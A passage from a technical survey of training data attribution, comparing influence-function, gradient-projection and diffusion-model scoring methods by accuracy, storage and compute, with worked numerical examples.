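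Reducing the compute is harder when each query needs its own scores. Chen and colleagues ran MAGIC on well-chosen combinations of queries and reconstructed the individual scores. With 100 runs for 500 queries, their best method reached about half the LDS of the full 500 runs: 0.45 compared with 0.91 on ResNet-9, and 0.55 compared with above 0.99 on the language model.

Fixing the randomness leaves open whether an example would matter in another run. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text under different seeds, batch sizes and optimisers. Spearman correlations between the rankings ranged from −0.01 to 0.09, and their top 5% overlapped about as much as chance would predict. The kinds of data that ranked highly were more consistent, with worked examples and bare arithmetic facts over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks in every run. A MAGIC ranking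 can therefore support the claim that a document raised the probability of an answer in this model, but not that the document teaches models in general to give that answer. Ilyas and Engstrom propose averaging over seeds to support the more general claim, which multiplies the compute required by the number of seeds.

The counterfactual is also slightly artificial, because MAGIC predicts the effect of a removal with every other example kept in its original batch. Deleting a file and running the usual training script will typically shuffle the remaining examples differently, which produces a different model.

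### Choosing a score by what is available

When only the final model is available, as with most openly released models, the usable scores are the dot product, the cosine and the damped influence function, all of which still require the training data. The evidence favours including curvature if the aim is to predict the results of retraining. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) found that more faithful curvature estimates generally gave better attribution, with smaller gains near convergence. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) preferred the cosine because influence functions tended to rank mislabelled or unusual images at the top. It based this preference on how coherent the top images looked, which is a fair criterion for finding related material but doesn't show that those images caused the output. It is sensible to compute the influence function at several damping values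 and keep the examples that rank near the top at all of them. If the top examples change completely from one value to the next, the ranking depends more on the damping than on the data.

Saved checkpoints make TracIn and SOURCE possible. TracIn is easier to implement, needs no curvature matrix, and works better with checkpoints taken while the loss is still falling. SOURCE is the better choice when training stopped early or had several stages, and when the goal is to predict the effect of removing training examples. For both methods, it is worth saving the learning-rate schedule and the optimiser's state along with the parameters, since computing scores for the wrong optimiser can halve their accuracy.

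MAGIC can be used when a training run can be replayed exactly. Quirke and colleagues recommend the method closest to full unrolling that the budget allows, which is good advice for questions about one particular model. MAGIC is best suited to a fine-tuning run of modest length with a few queries, or with many queries that can be averaged into one. Anyone who fine-tunes a released model can arrange this, but only the fine-tuning data will get scores. For pretraining, the results of Lee and colleagues suggest attributing short windows and retraining on a few dozen random subsets of each window before trusting the scores. In their experiments, the dot product at a single checkpoint had almost no correlation with those retrained models, so using it in place of MAGIC to save compute would have produced a close to random ranking.

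## Making the computation fit a large language model

The gradient of a single document is as large as the model. For a model with 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes per number, one gradient takes up 14 gigabytes, and the gradients of a million documents take up 14 petabytes. The curvature matrix has a row and a column for every parameter. Its 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries would fill about 100 exabytes, and no computer could invert it.

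Computing the score uᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹v in the right order saves some of this work. A program can apply the inverse to the query gradient u first, then take the dot product of the result with every training gradient v, so it needs one inverse product for each query instead of one for each document. It still needs an approximation of the inverse that is practical to compute, and it has to either store the training gradients or recompute them for every new query.

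### Curvature for one weight matrix

Most of a language model's parameters are in weight matrices. A matrix that turns 4,096 inputs into 16,384 outputs has 67 million weights, so its own block of the curvature matrix has 4.5 × 10¹⁵ entries.

K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) makes this block manageable by using the structure of the gradient. For each token, the matrix receives a vector of inputs, a, and backpropagation returns a vector s, the gradient with respect to the matrix's outputs. The gradient for the weight that connects input i to output j is then aᵢsⱼ, and an entry of the curvature block is the average of a product of two such terms. K-FAC ignores curvature between different layers. Within a layer, it treats the inputs and the output gradients as statistically independent, so that the average of the product splits in two:

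mean(aᵢsⱼ · aₖsₗ) ≈ mean(aᵢaₖ) × mean(sⱼsₗ)

The averages on the right form two small matrices, A (4,096 × 4,096) and S (16,384 × 16,384), with 285 million entries in total. The program applies the inverse to a gradient V, arranged in the shape of the weight matrix, by computing S⁻¹VA⁻¹.

The independence assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and processes two equally common kinds of token. One kind has a = (2, 0) and s = (1, 0), and the other has a = (0, 1) and s = (0, 2). Only two of the four weights get a nonzero gradient, and each has a true curvature of 2.

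| Weight | True curvature | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| input 1 to output 1 | 2 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 |
| input 1 to output 2 | 0 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| input 2 to output 1 | 0 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| input 2 to output 2 | 2 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 |

K-FAC assigns the highest curvature to a weight that has none. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC) repairs this particular error. It uses A and S only to choose a set of directions, and then measures the curvature along each direction. For one weight matrix, the steps are:

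1. Estimate A and S from a sample of text.
2. Find the eigenvectors of each. These are the directions along which the matrix only stretches a vector, and the amount of stretching is the eigenvalue. Pairing an eigenvector of A with one of S gives a direction in the space of the 67 million weights.
3. Express the gradients of a sample of sequences in these directions, and record the mean square of each coordinate. These mean squares are the corrected eigenvalues.
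4. To apply the damped inverse to a query gradient, express it in the same directions, divide each coordinate by its eigenvalue plus the damping, and convert back.

In the example, the directions are the four weights themselves, and step 3 gives the correct values 2, 0, 0 and 2. In a real layer, EK-FAC still leaves out any correlation between the chosen directions.

Grosse and colleagues also used the measurement in step 3 to handle long sequences. A document's gradient is a sum over its tokens. The curvature would grow in proportion to the number of tokens if their contributions were independent, and with the square of that number if they were identical. They estimated A and S as if tokens were independent, then took the mean squares from gradients summed over the whole sequence, which gives the right size for each direction even if the directions are imperfect. They set the damping in each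 layer to a tenth of its average eigenvalue.

EK-FAC stores both sets of eigenvectors and one eigenvalue per weight. For the 4,096 × 16,384 matrix, that is 352 million numbers, or 5.25 times the number of weights. For a square matrix, the ratio is 3. Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to models of up to 52 billion parameters, although they had to split the largest matrices' factors into smaller blocks.

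### Why two fits of EK-FAC differ

The gradients used to fit K-FAC and EK-FAC are computed on real input text, but unlike in training, the loss uses next tokens drawn at random from the model's own predictions. Using the real next tokens would give a different matrix, the empirical Fisher, which Grosse and colleagues consider a less suitable approximation here. Two fits to the same finished model differ because each has its own random draws and usually its own sample of documents.

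This noise shrinks as the sample grows. If a coordinate of the gradient is normally distributed, the mean of n squares has a relative standard error of √(2/n), which is 4.5% for 1,000 sequences and 1.4% for 10,000. Coordinates that are usually near zero but occasionally huge need many more sequences for the same accuracy. The error has little effect wherever the eigenvalue is well below the damping term λ.

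Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, distinguish this sampling error from the bias of the factored form, which remains however much text is used in the fit. Their alternative avoids the curvature matrix. It varies the parameters randomly around their trained values and scores a training example by how closely its loss rises and falls with the query's loss. This avoids the bias of EK-FAC but introduces sampling noise and settings that nobody yet knows how to choose on principle. They recommend it for small numbers of queries and for scoring individual tokens.

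### Working off the remaining error

The older way to compute (G + λI)⁻¹u is to start with a guess x and keep correcting it:

x ← x + α[u − (G + λI)x]

The correction is zero only when (G + λI)x = u, so the process can come as close to the exact answer as the compute budget allows. Each step multiplies G, estimated from a small batch of data, by a vector, which takes at least as much computation as a gradient. The step size α has to be small enough for the direction with the highest curvature. Along a direction with curvature h, each step multiplies the error by 1 − α(h + λ), so the flattest directions can take thousands of steps to converge. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that stopping after J steps acts like extra damping of about 1/(αJ), so someone who stops early to save time also changes the damping,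 without meaning to.

The ASTRA method multiplies each correction by the EK-FAC inverse, which makes all directions about equally steep for the iteration. If α = 1 and the iteration starts from zero, the first step gives exactly the EK-FAC answer, and further steps remove the error that EK-FAC left. In the tests, ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps.

On small image, tabular and text models, ASTRA predicted the outputs of retrained models with an LDS of around 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 after averaging over models trained with different seeds. The largest gain was for ResNet-9, a convolutional image classifier, where an ensemble of ASTRA scores reached 0.6 and EK-FAC reached 0.25. EK-FAC needs additional assumptions for convolutions, so this gap overstates what a language model would gain from ASTRA. The only language model in the tests was GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia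 text.

Wang and colleagues also computed scores for two small image classifiers using only the directions whose curvature exceeded a threshold, then lowered the threshold step by step. The LDS kept rising as they included flatter directions. Strong damping and some kinds of compression suppress these flatter directions.

ASTRA repeats its few hundred steps for every query. This adds relatively little time when the program has to go through the whole training set each time anyway, but a lot when the training gradients are already on disk and a query would otherwise take a fraction of a second.

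### Recomputing the training gradients

Grosse and colleagues recomputed training gradients instead of storing them, because reading a full-size gradient from disk takes longer than computing it again, and they used each recomputed gradient for many queries. They fitted the EK-FAC approximation, applied its inverse to all the query gradients, and kept the results in memory while they processed the training sequences one at a time.

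Each query gradient is also as large as the model, so only a handful would fit in memory. The researchers therefore compressed each one, layer by layer, to a matrix of rank 32, meaning a sum of 32 products of a column and a row. For a 4,096 × 16,384 matrix, this takes 655,000 numbers instead of 67 million. The influence scores hardly changed, and hundreds of queries then fit in memory.

To reduce computation, they also tried scoring only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query. They point out that this hides cases where a model generalises from text that has few words in common with the query, and that these cases are among the most interesting results influence functions can give.

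Recomputing the training gradients takes little storage and leaves them uncompressed, but answering new questions later requires another pass over the training data.

### Storing compressed gradients

To answer new queries quickly, a program has to store a small version of each training gradient. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, do this with random projection. They multiply each gradient by a random matrix, which turns billions of numbers into k numbers, typically a few thousand. The full algorithm is:

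1. Train several models, each on a random subset of the data.
2. For each model and each example, compute the gradient of the correct answer's log-odds, log[p/(1−p)]. Multiply it by a random matrix with normally distributed entries to get a vector φ of length k.
3. Stack the training examples' vectors as the rows of a matrix Φ, and compute φ(q)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ(zᵢ) for query q and each training example zᵢ.
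4. Average these numbers over the models, and multiply by the average of 1 − pᵢ.
5. Move every score towards zero by a fixed amount, and set those that would cross zero to zero.

For a single model, before the last step, the score is

TRAK(zᵢ, q) = φ(q)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ(zᵢ) · (1 − pᵢ)

This is an influence function in the compressed space. The k × k matrix ΦᵀΦ replaces the curvature matrix, and the factor 1 − pᵢ scales the log-odds gradient to the size of the ordinary loss gradient. There is no damping. Step 5 removes small scores, which are mostly noise, and keeps the remaining positive scores in the same order. On image classifiers and a fine-tuned BERT (an early language model), TRAK predicted the behavior of retrained models about as well as a method that needs thousands of training runs, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

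The random matrix is itself too large for a language model. With k = 4,096 and 7 billion parameters, it has 2.9 × 10¹³ entries. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024) introduced LoGra, which avoids the large matrix by projecting the two halves of the gradient separately. For each token, it multiplies the inputs a by one small random matrix and the output gradients s by another. It then forms the products of the shortened vectors and sums over tokens:

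compressed gradient = Σₜ (R_out sₜ)(R_in aₜ)ᵀ

Projecting both vectors to length 64 gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers for each weight matrix, without ever forming the full gradient. For the 4,096 × 16,384 matrix above, the two random matrices have 1.3 million entries in total, compared with 275 billion for an unfactorised projection to the same size.

*GRASS* (Hu, Melkonian and colleagues, 2025) reduces the arithmetic further. Its sparse projection adds each number of the gradient, with a random sign, to one of the k outputs, so the amount of arithmetic doesn't depend on k. FactGraSS, the version for language models, first discards most entries of a and s at random, then multiplies out what is left and applies the sparse projection. On GPT-2 with 4,096 numbers per layer, FactGraSS had an LDS of 0.236 and took 6 seconds for compression, compared with 0.234 and 22 seconds for LoGra. Keeping a random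 selection of entries and doing nothing else scored 0.239. At 256 numbers per layer, this random selection scored 0.103, slightly below LoGra's 0.119.

For Llama-3.1-8B, FactGraSS compressed about 2.7 times as many tokens per second as LoGra. Computing and saving gradients became only about 17% faster overall, because running the model forwards and backwards takes most of the time. At 8,600 tokens per second on one H200 processor, a billion tokens take 32 hours.

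### Low-rank storage and the 70-billion-parameter test

*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) found that LoGra spent 96% of its query time reading gradients from disk, even though they were compressed. LoRIF stores a rank-c approximation of LoGra's small matrix for each layer, usually with c = 1. At rank 1, a 64 × 64 matrix becomes one column and one row, or 128 numbers instead of 4,096. For the same storage, a larger projection at rank 1 gave better scores than a smaller projection at higher rank.

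A larger projection makes the compressed curvature matrix larger. For a GPT-2 layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, shrinking each side of the gradient by a factor of four leaves 147,456 numbers, and a square matrix with that many rows takes 87 gigabytes. LoRIF stores only the r directions with the highest curvature. In these directions it divides by the curvature plus λ, as usual, and in all the others it divides by λ alone. The other directions therefore still count toward the score, but their curvature is treated as zero, which does little harm if their true curvature is well below λ.

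Li, Le and colleagues compared the methods on GPT-2 small with about 233,000 Wikipedia training sequences and 487 queries. Dividing their storage totals by the number of sequences gives the storage per example.

| Method | Stored per example | Time for 487 queries | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, gradients recomputed | nothing | 20 hours | 0.394 |
| Dot product of projected gradients | 2.6 MB | 210 s | 0.058 |
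| LoGra | 2.6 MB | 211 s | 0.312 |
| LoRIF, rank 32 | 2.4 MB | 287 s | 0.343 |
| LoGra | 660 KB | 56 s | 0.214 |
| LoRIF, rank 1 | 76 KB | 26 s | 0.207 |
| LoGra | 165 KB | 16 s | 0.137 |
| LoRIF, rank 1 | 19 KB | 3 s | 0.139 |

LoRIF matches LoGra's accuracy with about a ninth of the storage. But both lose a lot of accuracy as the projection shrinks, and neither is as accurate as EK-FAC with uncompressed gradients. The storage column includes only the gradients. LoRIF also stores its r directions once for the whole dataset, which adds 604 million numbers for the GPT-2 layer above with r = 4,096. This fixed amount matters less for a larger corpus.

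The largest test used Apertus-70B, an open language model, and 3.8 million examples of its fine-tuning data. One full gradient would take 140 gigabytes. LoGra stored 513 kilobytes per example, and LoRIF stored 94 or 377, depending on the projection size. Retraining a model of this size many times is not feasible, so Li, Le and colleagues took a single training step on the top-ranked examples and measured how much the probability of the query text rose. LoGra's examples raised it by 0.18 percentage points, and LoRIF's raised it by 0.26 and 0.39 at the two sizes. On the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3, LoGra's examples raised it by 0.55 points. LoRIF's raised it by 0.50 with a twentieth of LoGra's storage and by 0.99 with 40% of it. These are good results for finding examples that make the query text more probable, but the test doesn't measure what would happen if those examples had been absent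 from training.

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, simplified LoRIF by leaving out the curvature and using only the last four blocks of the model. With 64 numbers per layer, they processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight H100 processors. Curvature changes the order of the examples, and dropping it in the GPT-2 comparison reduced the LDS from 0.312 to 0.058, so their argument that it is unnecessary when scores serve only to rank examples can't be right in general. Their method still worked as a filter, since models trained without the 20% of examples most aligned with unsafe answers were harder to jailbreak. This supports using gradient similarity to filter large groups of examples, a less demanding use than ranking the sources of one output.

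### Preserving distances does not preserve an inverse

Park and colleagues justify random projection by the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, but Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) show in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* that the lemma doesn't cover influence scores. The lemma guarantees that, with high probability, randomly projecting n vectors to order log(n)/ε² dimensions changes the distances between them by at most a fraction ε. That is a modest number of dimensions for a million documents. But an influence score also contains the inverse of a matrix, which the projection changes too.

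A case with two parameters shows why. Let the curvature be 100 in the first direction and 1 in the second, and let the query and the training example both have gradient (0, 1). The undamped score is 1. Now compress each gradient to one number by adding its two coordinates with random signs. The gradient becomes 1 or −1, which preserves its length. But the compressed curvature is 100 + 1 = 101, whatever the signs, so the score is 1/101, about a hundred times too small, because the compression has mixed the steep direction with the flat one.

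Hu, Hu and colleagues prove that, without damping, the compressed scores are exact for gradients that are combinations of the training gradients if the projection keeps all the directions with non-zero curvature distinct. This requires the sketch size, the number of entries left after compression, to be at least the rank of the curvature matrix, which is the number of such directions. If the sketch is smaller, no bound on the relative error holds for all gradients. In a large network the rank is usually close to the number of training examples, so each of a million documents would need a sketch of about a million numbers. A TRAK run with 50,000 images and a sketch size of 4,096 is far below its threshold. If it still predicts retraining well, the reason can't be that it reproduces the uncompressed, undamped scores.

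### Effective dimension

With damping, the required size depends on the effective dimension instead of the rank:

d(λ) = Σⱼ hⱼ/(hⱼ + λ)

Here hⱼ are the eigenvalues of the curvature matrix. A direction much steeper than λ counts as almost one, and a direction much flatter than λ counts as almost nothing. Consider a made-up spectrum with 1,022 non-zero eigenvalues:

| Eigenvalues | Contribution at λ = 0.01 | Contribution at λ = 1 |
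|---|---|---|
| 2 of size 100 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 20 of size 1 | 19.8 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 of size 0.01 | 500.0 | 9.9 |
| Effective dimension | 521.8 | 21.9 |

Raising the damping λ from 0.01 to 1 reduces the effective dimension by a factor of 24, almost entirely because the thousand flat directions contribute far less to it. The projection can then mix those directions together with little error, because λ dominates the divisor there.

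Hu, Hu and colleagues prove that a sketch size of order (d(λ) + log(1/δ))/ε² is enough to keep the error below ε with probability 1 − δ, and that a smaller order fails in some cases for normally distributed projections. A small error in this sense doesn't guarantee that the ranking is right, because the error is relative to the undamped scores of the two gradients with themselves, which can be much larger than the damped score between them. In the two-parameter case with λ = 100, the true score is 1/101 and the compressed score is 1/201. The error is only 0.005 by the theorem's measure, but the compressed score is about half the true score.

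The theory also shows a drawback of LoGra's two separate projections. Each has to be accurate by itself, so the total size grows as 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε², where ε is the error. Halving the error takes sixteen times as many numbers instead of four times as many. These results assume K-FAC curvature. The theory doesn't yet cover EK-FAC, whose corrected eigenvalues break the factored structure.

### Leakage from the query

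The results so far assume that the query gradient is a combination of the training gradients, but the gradient of a new text generally has a part that no such combination can produce. When the curvature matrix is built from the training gradients, this part contributes nothing to the true score, because no training example moves the model in that direction. After projection, it may affect the score, an effect that Hu, Hu and colleagues call leakage.

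For instance, suppose the curvature is 1 in the first direction and 0 in the second, the training gradient is (1, 0), and the query gradient is (0, 1). The true score is zero for any damping λ. A projection that adds the two coordinates turns both gradients and the curvature into 1, so the compressed score is 1/(1 + λ). The training example now appears to support the query, although it has no influence on it. If the projection subtracted one coordinate from the other, the example would appear to oppose the query.

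Leakage shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. Its bound is weaker than the one for the rest of the score, because it requires m to grow with the rank rather than the effective dimension, and it gets worse as λ decreases. Leakage may be milder in practice than this bound suggests. Hu, Hu and colleagues tested three small image classifiers with 5,000 training examples each and five random projections. The total error, including leakage, began to fall once m was about as large as d(λ).

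### Setting sketch size and damping together

Heavy damping makes the compressed scores agree with the uncompressed ones, but both may then be poor predictions of retraining. In the experiments of Hu, Hu and colleagues, the damping with the best LDS was usually in the middle of the range, while the compression error kept favouring higher values. They recommend two stages:

1. With the largest affordable sketch, try a range of damping values on a small validation set, and keep the value that best predicts the outcome of interest.
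2. With that damping fixed, choose a sketch size of C times d(λ). A value of C between 10 and 100 was enough in their tests.

For the made-up spectrum at λ = 1, this gives between about 220 and 2,200 numbers.

The order of the stages matters because of what Wang and colleagues found about flat directions. Their result is compatible with the theory, even though the theory allows a projection to lose these directions. The theory concerns agreement with the damped score, while Wang and colleagues measured agreement with retrained models. If someone raises λ until a small sketch looks accurate, the sketch may be reproducing scores that have already lost the useful information.

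Estimating d(λ) doesn't require the full curvature matrix. If the matrix is the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ over n training gradients, its non-zero eigenvalues are the same as those of the n × n table of dot products between the gradients, divided by n. A few thousand documents are enough for a first estimate, although a small sample tends to give too low a value.

Repeating the projection with new random seeds is also worthwhile. On a sample of perhaps 10,000 documents, five seeds give five scores for each document. If a document's scores vary across seeds by as much as neighbouring documents in the ranking differ, the order of those documents is arbitrary. The extra projections add fairly little computation when they share one pass through the model. Judging from the speeds for Llama-3.1-8B, compression takes about an eighth of the time with FactGraSS and a quarter with LoGra.

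Rerunning the sketch with new seeds shows how noisy the scores are, but not whether they are biased. In the two-parameter case, all four combinations of signs give 1/101 when the correct score is 1, so five seeds would agree perfectly on a score that is about a hundred times too small. Detecting this bias requires changing the sketch size m. If doubling m noticeably changes the scores, the sketch is too small.

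Bergson, a library by Quirke and colleagues, can store compressed training gradients on disk and use fast approximate search to find the highest scores, or it can stream the training data past a fixed set of queries and save only the scores, with no compression. Its curvature options include K-FAC and EK-FAC. Streaming is better for a few queries known in advance because it avoids projection error. Before building a store for many later queries, it is sensible to stream a sample of documents for a few queries and check that scores from the compressed gradients rank them similarly.

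## Scoring training images and videos for a diffusion model

For a language model with fixed parameters, a program can compute the loss on a document and its gradient exactly, but for a diffusion model it can only estimate an image's loss and gradient from a sample of noise strengths and noise patterns. Two runs of the same attribution method on the same diffusion model can therefore rank the training images differently, even without random projection.

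The query raises a separate difficulty because the probability of a generated image is impractical to compute. A language model gives the probability of a text directly, one token at a time, but a diffusion model builds an image over many denoising steps, and the image's probability is a sum over all the possible sequences of steps that lead to it. Attribution methods therefore measure influence on a substitute, most often the denoising loss of the generated image, and the choice of substitute matters a great deal.

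### Averaging over draws

To compute the loss on an image x, the program picks a timestep t, which sets the strength of the noise, and a random noise pattern ε. In many models t runs from 1 (almost clean) to 1,000 (almost pure noise). The program mixes image and noise into xₜ = aₜx + bₜε, where aₜ shrinks and bₜ grows with t. The loss is

L(x; θ) = E[‖ε_θ(xₜ, t) − ε‖²]

where ε_θ is the network's prediction of the noise and E averages over t and ε. One pair (t, ε) is a draw. If g(x; t, ε) is the gradient for one draw, the estimate from m independent draws is

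ĝ(x) = (1/m) Σᵢ g(x; tᵢ, εᵢ)

This estimate is correct on average. Its variance is σ²/m, where m is the number of draws and σ² is the variance of a single draw's gradient, summed over all parameters. Halving the typical error takes four times as many draws, and each draw needs a forward and a backward pass through the network.

A dot-product score multiplies two such estimates, û for the query and v̂ for the training image. If they use separate draws, the variance of the score is

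Var(û · v̂) = (1/m)(ūᵀΣᵥū + v̄ᵀΣᵤv̄) + (1/m²) tr(ΣᵤΣᵥ)

Here ū and v̄ are the true average gradients, Σᵤ and Σᵥ are the covariance matrices of single-draw gradients, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The last term comes from the product of the two errors. In a network with many parameters, it can be larger than the 1/m part when m is small. Suppose the 1/m part equals 1 and the 1/m² part equals 10 for a single draw. The variance is then 11 with one draw, 0.2 with ten and 0.011 with a hundred, so the first few extra draws help the most.

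Sampling noise also distorts cosine similarity, because it makes the estimated gradient longer. The expected squared length of ĝ is the true squared length plus σ²/m. If the true squared length is 1 and σ² is 15, a single draw has a squared length of about 16, and dividing by its length shrinks the cosine to roughly a quarter of its proper size. With 15 draws, the cosine is about 70% of that size. Images with noisier gradients have their cosines shrunk more, so a cosine ranking from few draws is biased against them.

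### Sharing the draws

A ranking depends on differences between scores. Suppose sampling gives the scores of training images A and B a standard deviation of 0.10 each. If the errors are independent, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of 0.14. But if the program uses the same timesteps and noise patterns for both images, the errors tend to rise and fall together and partly cancel:

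Var(S_A − S_B) = Var(S_A) + Var(S_B) − 2 Cov(S_A, S_B)

With a correlation of 0.9 between the errors, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 0.045. Independent sampling would need ten times as many draws to match that. In simulation, this technique is called common random numbers.

Several diffusion methods also give the query the same draws as the training images, and average the products pair by pair:

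S = (1/m) Σᵢ u(tᵢ, εᵢ) · v(tᵢ, εᵢ)

Wu, Paschalidou and colleagues (2026), in *Motion Attribution for Video Generation*, describe this as reducing variance without changing the target. Strictly speaking, it does change the target, since the average of a product is not the product of the averages:

E[u · v] = ū · v̄ + tr Cov(u, v)

In a model with one parameter and two equally likely draws, the query's gradient might be 3 on the first draw and −1 on the second. Training image A has gradients 2 and −1 on the same draws, and training image B has 1 and 1. Multiplying the averages gives A a score of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and B a score of 1 × 1 = 1. Pairing the draws, which means multiplying the gradients on each draw and then averaging, gives A (6 + 1)/2 = 3.5 and B (3 − 1)/2 = 1. The ranking reverses even though neither result has sampling error. Pairing adds a term that raises the scores of images whose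 gradients change from draw to draw in the same way as the query's.

The usual derivation of influence supports the product of averages, because the draws for each image in training don't depend on any later query. Sharing draws still does better in retraining tests. When Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, switched their method TID from shared to independent draws, its result in a retraining test on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.835 to 0.758, where 0.5 is chance. They used 32 draws, so the gain from sharing could come from lower variance, from estimating a different quantity, or from both. Repeating the comparison with several hundred draws would help separate the two, since the variance would shrink but the difference in what is estimated would remain.

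### How many timesteps a stable ranking takes

*Variance Reduction for Gradients from Diffusion Teachers* (Bettencourt, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how quickly a ranking stabilizes as the number of timesteps grows. It compares ordinary random sampling with stratified sampling, which divides the range of timesteps into m equal bins and draws one from each. A stratified sample can't bunch up at one end of the range, takes no more compute than a random sample, and is still correct on average.

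The experiment used Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B, a text-to-video model with 1.3 billion parameters, and 11 clips from VIDGEN-1M, a public video dataset. Each clip served once as the query, with the other ten as candidates. The score was the cosine between gradients compressed to 512 numbers, averaged over shared draws. Each ranking was then correlated with the ranking from the full set of 768 timesteps.

| Timesteps per clip | Correlation, random | Correlation, stratified | Saving from stratifying |
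|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.065 | 0.166 | 2.4× |
| 16 | 0.245 | 0.407 | 1.8× |
| 64 | 0.616 | 0.805 | 3.8× |
| 256 | 0.813 | 0.916 | 2.9× |
| 768 | 0.934 | 1.000 | 1.3× |

The last column shows how many times more random timesteps are needed to match the stratified result. Bettencourt and colleagues point out that the bottom row is not a fair comparison, because a stratified sample of 768 reproduces the reference.

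With 16 random timesteps, the ranking of ten clips correlated only weakly with the ranking at full budget. The correlation might be higher in ordinary use. Eleven clips from a general dataset may all be about equally unrelated, so their scores are close together and easy to reorder, whereas a near-copy of the query would probably reach the top with far fewer timesteps. On the other hand, the experiment fixed the random seed for the noise patterns, so the table mostly reflects the choice of timesteps, and new noise patterns would add variation. The full-budget reference also uses the same method with more timesteps, so the correlations measure only sampling noise.

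Stable rankings take a lot of compute at this scale. Computing one clip's gradient at a single timestep takes about 54 seconds on an A100 processor. At 64 timesteps, each clip takes nearly an hour, and 10,000 clips would take about 400 days on one processor.

### Timesteps that inflate influence

Sampling noise would do less harm if all timesteps produced gradients of similar length. Xie, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, found large differences when they adapted TracIn, which adds up gradient products over checkpoints. Their version, Diffusion-TracIn, averages the query's gradient over evenly spaced timesteps and several noise patterns. For each training image, it uses the single timestep and noise pattern that training used:

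Diffusion-TracIn(z, q) = Σₖ ηₖ ū(θₖ) · v(θₖ; t_train, ε_train)

The sum runs over checkpoints, and ηₖ is the learning rate. Gradients were largest at late, noisy timesteps in a model trained on 10,000 paintings from two styles (ArtBench-2). Images whose recorded timestep was in that range got large scores, positive or negative, for all kinds of queries. In a model trained on 100,000 celebrity faces from CelebA, Xie and colleagues pooled the ten highest-scoring images for each of 16 queries and found that only 31% of the pooled images were distinct.

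To test the effect of the timestep, they took 500 training paintings with scores near zero and recomputed each score at the timestep with the longest gradient. These paintings moved up an average of 4,287 places out of 10,000 when ranked by the size of the score. But if they were the 500 paintings with the smallest scores, shuffling the ranking at random would have moved them up by about 4,750 places on average. The test shows that changing the timestep changes the ranking, but showing that gradient length matters would require a control with randomly chosen timesteps.

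Diffusion-ReTrac, their correction, divides the training image's gradient by its length and does the same for the query's gradient at every timestep before averaging. The share of distinct images among the top ten then rose:

| Training set | Diffusion-TracIn | Diffusion-ReTrac |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.313 | 0.956 |
| ArtBench-2 | 0.293 | 0.812 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.586 | 0.900 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.725 | 0.856 |

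Random lists from 100,000 images would score close to 1 for variety, so variety alone doesn't show that a ranking is right. A more informative test used a model trained on 5,000 aeroplane photographs and 200 handwritten zeros. For aeroplane queries, Diffusion-TracIn often put zeros at the top and did worse than random selection. Diffusion-ReTrac mostly returned aeroplanes for aeroplanes and zeros for zeros. The bias didn't show when Xie and colleagues scored each image against itself to find outliers. Zeros made up 88% of the top 100 with Diffusion-TracIn and 86% with Diffusion-ReTrac, probably because unusual images have long gradients anyway.

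Whether the effect of gradient length is a bias depends on what the score is meant to measure. A score for what happened in one run should count gradient length. But training typically visits an image many times at different timesteps, and a handful of checkpoints records only a few of those visits. An image that was at a noisy timestep at one checkpoint therefore gets a higher score by chance. If the score is meant to describe the image rather than the run, it makes sense to remove this effect.

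The Diffusion-ReTrac experiments did not include retraining, but Liu and colleagues later used retraining to test normalisation. Restoring gradient lengths in TID lowered its result from 0.835 to 0.783. The size of the problem also varies between models. In the Wan video model, Bettencourt and colleagues found that gradient length was roughly constant across timesteps, except near the clean end, where it was low. Plotting gradient length against timestep for a few dozen training images takes little compute and shows how much the length varies in a given model.

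### An unjustified measure that scored better

The gradient of the denoising loss seems the obvious one to use, because training minimises this loss and it is the usual substitute for the probability of the image. In *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023) tried other quantities in the TRAK formula, which computes an influence function on randomly projected gradients. One was the squared size of the network's prediction, ‖ε_θ(xₜ, t)‖², which doesn't involve the true noise. They call the method that uses it D-TRAK.

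They tested it on a model trained on CIFAR-2, a two-class subset of CIFAR-10, with gradients projected to 4,096 numbers and one noise pattern per timestep. In every case, they measured how well the scores predicted the ordinary denoising loss of models retrained on random subsets. The table gives the LDS for generated images.

| Quantity differentiated | 10 timesteps | 100 timesteps | 1,000 timesteps |
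|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising loss | 0.051 | 0.121 | 0.155 |
| Loss weighted to bound the image's probability | 0.035 | 0.038 | 0.058 |
| Squared size of the prediction | 0.162 | 0.226 | 0.239 |
| Average of the prediction | 0.168 | 0.208 | 0.215 |
| Largest entry of the prediction | 0.040 | 0.081 | 0.159 |

The gradient of the squared prediction was a better predictor of the denoising loss than the gradient of the loss itself. With ten timesteps, the squared prediction did slightly better than the loss did with a thousand. It also did better on held-out real images, with 0.324 for the squared prediction and 0.224 for the loss at 1,000 timesteps.

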